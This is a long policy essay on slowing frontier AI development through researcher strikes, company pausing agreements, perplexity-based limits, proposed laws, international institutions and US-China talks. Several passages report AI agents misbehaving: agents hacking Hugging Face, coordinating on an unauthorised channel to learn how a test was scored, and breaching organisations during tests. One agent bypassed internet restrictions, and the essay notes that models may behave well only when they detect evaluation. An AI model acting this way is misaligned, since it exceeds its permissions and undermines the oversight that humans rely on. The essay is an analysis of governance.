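How quickly automation weakens a strike depends on whether AI systems can continue the research without the strikers. At the growth rates given earlier (a factor of 3 a year from algorithms and 3.75 from everything else), a year-long strike that stopped all work on algorithms would delay progress by about 5.4 months. If AI systems could keep half of the algorithmic progress going, the delay would fall to 2.7 months, and if they could keep four-fifths going, to about one month.

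But AI systems might do four-fifths of the tasks and still be unable to finish a project without people. A strike would then stop the work on algorithms as completely as before. It might even be easier to organise, because a company that needed 1,000 researchers when people did everything might need only 200 for the remaining fifth, and a smaller group can agree more easily. On this assumption, researchers would keep their power, or even gain some, until AI systems learned the last few tasks, and would then lose it abruptly.

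Events in 2026 fit the second possibility better. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when researchers across the industry were winning concessions, so automating programming hadn't made them dispensable. Astral Codex Ten warns that self-improving AI could begin to make them obsolete as early as 2027. If so, researchers should use their leverage now to obtain safeguards that will outlast it, such as a law or outside inspectors with access to the company's systems. A promise that depends on the threat of a strike would become unenforceable at about the time an intelligence explosion became possible.

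The AGI Society has no such leverage, since few of its members do work that a frontier developer would struggle to replace. Within two days, *Pacing the Frontier* gathered about as many signatures from frontier employees as the Society has counted attendees at its conferences since 2008. The Society could invite those employees to its meetings and offer a neutral place to work on monitoring tools. It would have to recruit them before it could organise a strike, and a society founded to promote AGI would be an odd choice for researchers who wanted to hold AGI back.

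## Agreements among AI companies

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI systems, so an agreement among them could stop the largest training runs directly. No society of individual researchers could do that, because a researcher who quits takes away only one person's skills and the company keeps its computers, models and plans. But companies answer to investors and compete for the same customers, and they may break the law if they agree to hold back.

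### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, worked out how such an agreement could operate:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
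5. Developers resume work only when they reach set safety thresholds.

If only the company that found a danger paused, its rivals could overtake it, so every company would have a reason to test less thoroughly. A shared pause reduces the competitive disadvantage of reporting a danger. It also begins only when there is evidence of danger, so companies that disagree about the chance of a catastrophe could still sign the agreement in advance.

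Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another. They could all use the same auditor and promise to pause if any model failed its tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pauses.

The leading developer would have the most to lose, because it would probably fail a test first. A company a year behind might have little related work to pause and could use the time to catch up. The tests also have to work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that recognised a test might behave well only during the test.

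### The antitrust obstacle

The executives who worried about antitrust law after Coxon's resignation had some reason to. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by their effect on competition. An agreement among rivals to delay better products looks much like an agreement to limit output.

Good intentions might not protect an agreement among AI companies to pause development from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler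 not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A short pause to prevent a catastrophe is easier to defend than either agreement, but no court has ruled on one.

Companies can lawfully pause at the same time if each decides independently, and they can jointly ask the government for a law. This may be one reason their executives have made so many proposals in public essays. The government could also permit them to coordinate. Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect companies that follow them from antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

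The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on safety. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, called the request "dubious" in Townhall. A government that wanted a pause could remove the antitrust obstacle fairly quickly, but President Trump doesn't want a pause.

### Early promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. One developer could therefore warn the others through the forum, but members have no duty to pause development when warned.

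At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, went further. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

Anthropic had already made a similar pledge in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer in the assurance game would behave this way if it expected its rivals to race.

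By June Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair, but a company that promises to stop alone may have to choose between breaking its word and losing its influence over the field. Anthropic gave up its own promise to stop alone in February, before it had to make that choice.

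### The Hugging Face incident and its aftermath

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

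Under a coordinated pausing agreement, the attack would probably have counted as a failed test, and OpenAI's rivals would have had to pause related work. Instead, each company decided for itself whether to pause. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither decision obliged Google, Meta or xAI to do anything.

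On 12 September, about six weeks after the employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with much the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that America seek to coordinate with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

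OpenAI soon stopped work again after an agent in a training run bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them.

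On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its main terms cover how companies supervise their work, and a company could meet them while training new models as fast as before.

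The promise about evaluators has already weakened. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises the companies for letting evaluators in but finds that the evaluators aren't getting full employee-like access. He attributes this mostly to trade secrets. Companies that guard their methods from one another will find it hard to show an outsider everything, even if they mean well.

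### Perplexity as a shared limit

Any agreement on pace needs a way to tell when a developer has advanced too far. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers measure perplexity, and released years of OpenAI's figures.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that a test text has N tokens and that the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the ones that actually came next. Its log-perplexity is

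−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The table converts OpenAI's figures into typical probabilities for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
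| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but possibly transformative |

Pachocki warned that AI could bring an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. They could show this improvement with, for example, a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026)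 notes that he also left open who would check compliance.

Companies can't yet compare their scores. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which rivals presumably don't have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, they score 0.80 and 0.67, so the second would already have passed through Pachocki's window without being any better.

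Developers could correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, so an independent body would have to keep it secret and run the tests. The companies could solve these practical problems if they wanted to.

It would be harder to account for progress after pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that period.

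No one knows which score is dangerous, either. Developers learned what a model with a score of 0.76 could do only by building one. No model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, but Pachocki doesn't know what the lowest possible score is. Near that score, a tiny improvement might correspond to a large gain in ability.

One advantage of perplexity over training compute as a basis for limits is that it reflects better pretraining methods as well as bigger computers. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits. It would be a reasonable warning sign alongside tests of what finished models can do, but limits based on it alone would leave too much progress uncontrolled.

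### The proposals of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a broader plan. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the world should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out their two principles:

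- The limits should exist even for a perfectly aligned system, because people might lose control of something they couldn't understand. They could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable themselves.
- Developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

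They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and called on other developers to say the same.

This is a striking position for a company founded to build AGI, but a limit "relative to people" is hard to define. OpenAI calls perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts tokens, its closest approximation to a model's IQ. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people are so bad at this task that even small language models beat them, so by that measure AI passed humans years ago. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

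Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before they trained it, used it internally or released it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training or release if the risks were unacceptable.
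- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside companies with employee-like access.
- **A waiting period.** A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** Regulators could stop the training or use of a model whose safety and security didn't match its abilities.

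The waiting period is the rule aimed most directly at preventing a singularity. In Yudkowsky's example, AI designers double their own speed infinitely many times in four years. If each generation had to wait 90 days before working on the next, and older models made no progress in the meantime, ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of four, and infinitely many could never be completed. But the designers could still approach four doublings a year, a sixteenfold annual increase, so the rule would replace the singularity with very fast exponential growth.

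Older models would keep working during the wait, which would weaken the rule. Companies could also avoid the rule by dividing one large advance into several small ones. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Regulators would have to decide whether such releases counted as major advances.

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He also wants a clearer answer about a full stop to AI development. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that objection would not apply if those states paused too. Amodei also believes developers can build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation for this belief. If Amodei is wrong about that, his plan would give people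 more time to prepare for superintelligence but no reliable way to survive it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. He said the company would use the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and improve alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

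Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that customers can still use all the current models. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which researchers can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make its successors more capable.

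Anthropic has also moved staff to safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved and more than 100 others were following. This may matter more than the delay to its next model, since some of these employees had worked on making models more capable.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

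Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the original date. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, and treats this as a sign that the November announcement was partly publicity. But the filing also makes the delay more credible, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

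### The case against pacing

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubts that the industry needs to slow down together. In September he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, which suggests that a company can be careful without an agreement. He also argued that companies would make AI safer by using most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards AI self-improvement, and Meta has pledged to use its computing power this way.

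Thayer proposes extending that pledge to every frontier developer, with at least 75% of computing power going to outside users. He cites an estimate that the share is now below 40%. Raising it from 40% to 75% would cut the computing power left for development from 60% to 25% of the total, a factor of 2.4. At the growth rates given earlier for hardware and investment, total computing power would grow enough to make up the difference in about eight months. The pledge could usefully delay development, but it wouldn't limit how capable AI became.

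Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the frontier developers, so it would lose money in a long slowdown. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers should make AI safe by working in the open, where others could examine their work. Such scrutiny does find faults, but it helps little once a company has released a dangerous model that it can't recall.

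Trump objects that America would fall behind, a position the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* on the day he signed the accord. Thayer likewise praises the accord for setting safety standards without stalling American development while China continues. This argument is strong against a long pause by America alone, but weak against short delays. Amodei estimates that American developers are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead.

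### Restraint without a law

Companies have kept the promises that also served their own interests. Anthropic needs to protect its model weights from theft, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. OpenAI had to regain control of its agents before it could safely sell access to them. Investors don't seem to have punished restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may not explain the rise.

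A company that pauses still risks losing ground to its rivals. OpenAI said that its September pause had been expensive and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge for much the same reason. A company might well pause for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure, but it is much less likely to do so when its next model is nearly ready, no accident has happened and a rival is about to release something better. An agreement to prevent an intelligence explosion would have to hold in those circumstances.

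Contracts and securities law can enforce a few promises, such as giving an evaluator access or making accurate statements to shareholders, but they don't oblige a company to stop development. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

An American law could remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a short delay, because the closest rivals are American. A company that delayed alone for six weeks would lose almost half of a three-month lead over another company in California, but a law that delayed both equally would leave that lead intact. Longer delays would be riskier, because two 90-day waits in a year could set American companies back by up to six months, which might be all of America's lead over China.

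## International agencies, joint laboratories and scientific panels

A U.S. law could make every American developer wait, but making Chinese developers wait too would require an arrangement between governments. Most proposals for one copy an existing international body, so the history of those bodies is the best evidence of what an AGI version could do.

Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed the proposals in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* and sorted them by function:

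- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- doing joint research
- distributing benefits and access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four possible bodies. A commission of experts could help governments if it kept politics out of its work. A joint project could speed up safety research if it was efficient and could get access to companies' models. A "collaborative" could acquire AI systems and distribute them to poorer countries, provided people there could make full use of them. The fourth body would set international standards for the most advanced models.

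Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The table compares MAGIC with the four precedents people cite most often.

| | Members | Powers | Who pays | What it would leave unsolved for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)** | Nearly every government | Assesses published research | Governments, voluntarily; the scientists work unpaid | Nobody has to act on the findings |
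| **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** | About 180 states | Inspects nuclear material and reports violations to the UN Security Council | Member states, with rich ones paying most | The most powerful states face the least inspection |
| **CERN, the European particle physics laboratory** | 25 states, nearly all European | Runs shared experiments and publishes the results | Member states, according to national income | Other laboratories can carry on |
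| **Intelsat, a satellite network founded in 1964** | A few Western-aligned countries at first, about 80 by 1973 | Owned and ran the satellites | Members, in proportion to their shares | The main rival stayed outside |
| **MAGIC (proposed)** | Any state that signs | Would alone develop advanced AI | Member states jointly | America and China would both have to join |

### Assessing the evidence

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and its first report, two years later, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992. Hundreds of scientists summarise published research for the panel, which does none itself, and government delegates then approve the main summary line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved the findings can't easily dispute them afterwards. Agreement on the science hasn't led to much restraint, though. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have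 risen by more than 60% since 1988.

The IPCC model would suit AGI less well. Much of the best evidence about AGI is inside companies that now publish less than they used to, whereas climate scientists publish their data. A full IPCC assessment takes five years or more, which is far too slow for AI. AI researchers are also deeply divided over the chance that AI will cause human extinction, while climate scientists agree on what is causing warming. If delegates had to approve every line of a report on AGI, it might contain little more than a statement that experts disagree, though even that could be useful to a minister who had heard from only one side.

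The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) reports that the panel has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed over American objections. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Official scientific advice has thus changed a great deal since the AAAI panel of 2009, which was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. But the UN panel, like the IPCC, has no power to give orders.

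### What inspectors missed in Iraq

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA's inspectors visit countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, measure their nuclear material and compare the amounts with the countries' records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it tries to inspect often enough to notice the loss of that much plutonium before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The inspections cost somewhat more than €150 million a year, which is very little by the standards of frontier AI companies.

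Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They found the declared material in place and reported no violation. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by several methods, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. Iraq had also started a plan, after invading Kuwait, to take monitored reactor fuel and make a bomb from it between inspections.

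In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres would repeat the mistake the agency made in Iraq. The inspectorate would also have to visit much more often than twice a year, because a developer could complete a training run in a few months.

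### How North Korea left

In 1992, inspectors in North Korea took samples showing that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them examine two waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, but expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and withdrew the next month. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

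The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. Governments had more than 13 years between the first warning and the first test, but didn't stop it. They might have only a few months after a member withdrew from an AGI agreement, so the agreement would probably need to specify how the other members would respond.

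The IAEA also has an easier political task than an AI agency would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspections, so the agency mainly checks countries that have no nuclear weapons. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect America and China, where the most advanced developers are, and either country could veto any Security Council punishment against it.

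### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 an American committee whose members included Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone couldn't control nuclear technology, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every dangerous plant, and leave safe activities to individual countries. Anyone else running a dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

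President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June. It failed mainly over two clauses. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and regarded its veto as essential protection. Baruch also wanted America to keep its bombs until the control system was working, by which time the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead wanted every country to destroy its bombs within three months of an agreement, with inspections to come later.

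In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement. Stalin already had a bomb programme, so he might have refused any version of it.

Talks on AGI would probably face the same two problems. If Amodei is right that American developers are six to twelve months ahead, America would want to keep its best systems until inspections were working, and China would suspect that America was trying to make its lead permanent. An agreement could reduce this suspicion by having both countries stop in small, matching steps, but neither will accept even the first step unless it can check that the other has taken it.

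### MAGIC and CERN

MAGIC is more like the authority of 1946 than like CERN. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, though anyone could still build narrow systems. *Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, adds closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and a worldwide limit on computing power. Researchers from many countries would study how to control powerful AI and go further only when world leaders and AI experts judged it safe.

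A single project is attractive because it would have no competitors to race and so no reason to cut its precautions. It could also avoid the unilateralist's curse if its members voted on each dangerous step.

CERN shows that former enemies can run an expensive laboratory together for decades, but its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members can be this open because a particle accelerator gives no country a decisive advantage. If MAGIC published its methods, outsiders could copy them, and if it kept them secret, staff from any member country might still take them home. CERN has also never needed a monopoly, and its budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year wouldn't support a frontier developer.

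Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce one, which are the most difficult questions. Governments that could stop everyone else from training advanced AI would already have done most of what preventing a singularity requires, whether or not they also built a laboratory. They would use the laboratory mainly to decide what happens next. Since MAGIC would go ahead once its members thought it was safe, it is a way to delay and steer a singularity, and would prevent one only if its members never thought it safe to proceed.

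### Intelsat and American leadership

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, and that the Manhattan Project and CERN are therefore poor models. Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites, which was commercially and strategically important. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and began with about 61% of the shares and votes. Other countries gained more influence as the network grew, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

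A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, turns this into a rough design. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control over the computers and model weights among themselves. The author believes most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI development and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, but isn't confident about all the details.

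With 52% of the votes, America could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. The other members would be protected by their share of the hardware and weights, and by any requirement for a larger majority. If a decision required two-thirds, for example, America would need the support of members with about 15% of the votes. That is a weak check, but America would have little reason to join a project in which its allies could outvote it on everything.

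This plan is more realistic than MAGIC because America and its allies could begin without Chinese consent. Its main weakness is that China, left outside, could start a rival project. The Soviet Union didn't join Intelsat and set up its own network in 1971, but a rival AGI project, unlike a second satellite network, could harm everybody. Merging the Western developers would leave fewer competitors, which usually makes the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues safer. However, it might turn a commercial race into a contest between two blocs strongly averse to losing.

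Satellites also differ from AGI in that a communications network becomes more useful with every country that joins, so Intelsat had good reason to admit new members. Each new member of an AGI project would be another place from which its secrets could leak. When Forethought posted *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* online for discussion, one reader thought that a multilateral project would find it hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea unworkable. MAGIC has the same problem, but leaks are a greater threat to a project that excludes China.

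### What the UN has done

In May 2025 Jerome Glenn, who heads a futures research group called the Millennium Project, chaired a panel that advised the UN on AGI. It reported to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, and its members included Bengio and Russell. The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider:

- a global observatory to track progress and give early warnings
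- an international system for certifying that AGI systems are safe
- a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details for later
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI

The two bodies the Assembly set up that August, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, were milder. The Dialogue is a regular meeting of governments and other groups. More than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended the first one, in Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the Assembly won't have a chance to review them and perhaps give them stronger powers until 2027 or 2028. Any country can propose a resolution before then, but Oweke doubted that the companies' calls for a slowdown would materially change the UN's work in the short run.

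Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments could slow development. On this view, the UN's job is to make sure everyone else has a say. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents, since it would be wasteful for every country to build its own system.

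### The Barbados summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

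The framework wouldn't bind anyone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) also reports that the organisers planned no negotiated agreement and kept military AI off the agenda. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that America or China had committed to anything. The final declaration named no donors for a proposed $3 billion fund to help poorer countries.

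Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. Even if governments meet Guterres's deadline, effective computing power would grow about elevenfold by then at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate.

Smaller groups of countries are also acting. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that a country buying access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency.

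Macron's idea would give countries without frontier developers some power, because those developers need customers. But it applies only to products, so a company could keep its most capable model for internal research, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin, and sell an older one.

### Talks between America and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been holding their own talks. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and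 set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thought an AI agent that broke into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are one example. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations would allow.

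On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that technical talks had taken place but were "still a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more hopeful in a speech that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported a day later. Its *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

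Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the gathering that America opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But the next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and added that this had nothing to do with competition between them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The same week, America tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

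UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that China and the United States scheduled their next AI session for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

So far, each government has agreed only to measures that require little sacrifice. An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but a country could use it to report an intelligence explosion only after one had begun, and might choose not to. The meetings may do more good by showing each side how worried the other is. In the assurance game, rivals hold back only when each believes the other is afraid too, and a president's public statement that AI may be "too super" is some evidence of fear.

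The governments also disagree about where any rules should come from. China wants the UN to have the central role, as its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration distrusts the UN and prefers to deal with Xi directly. A bilateral agreement would be faster and would cover most of the developers that matter today, but it would leave out nearly everyone affected by it.

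### Who would have the right to decide

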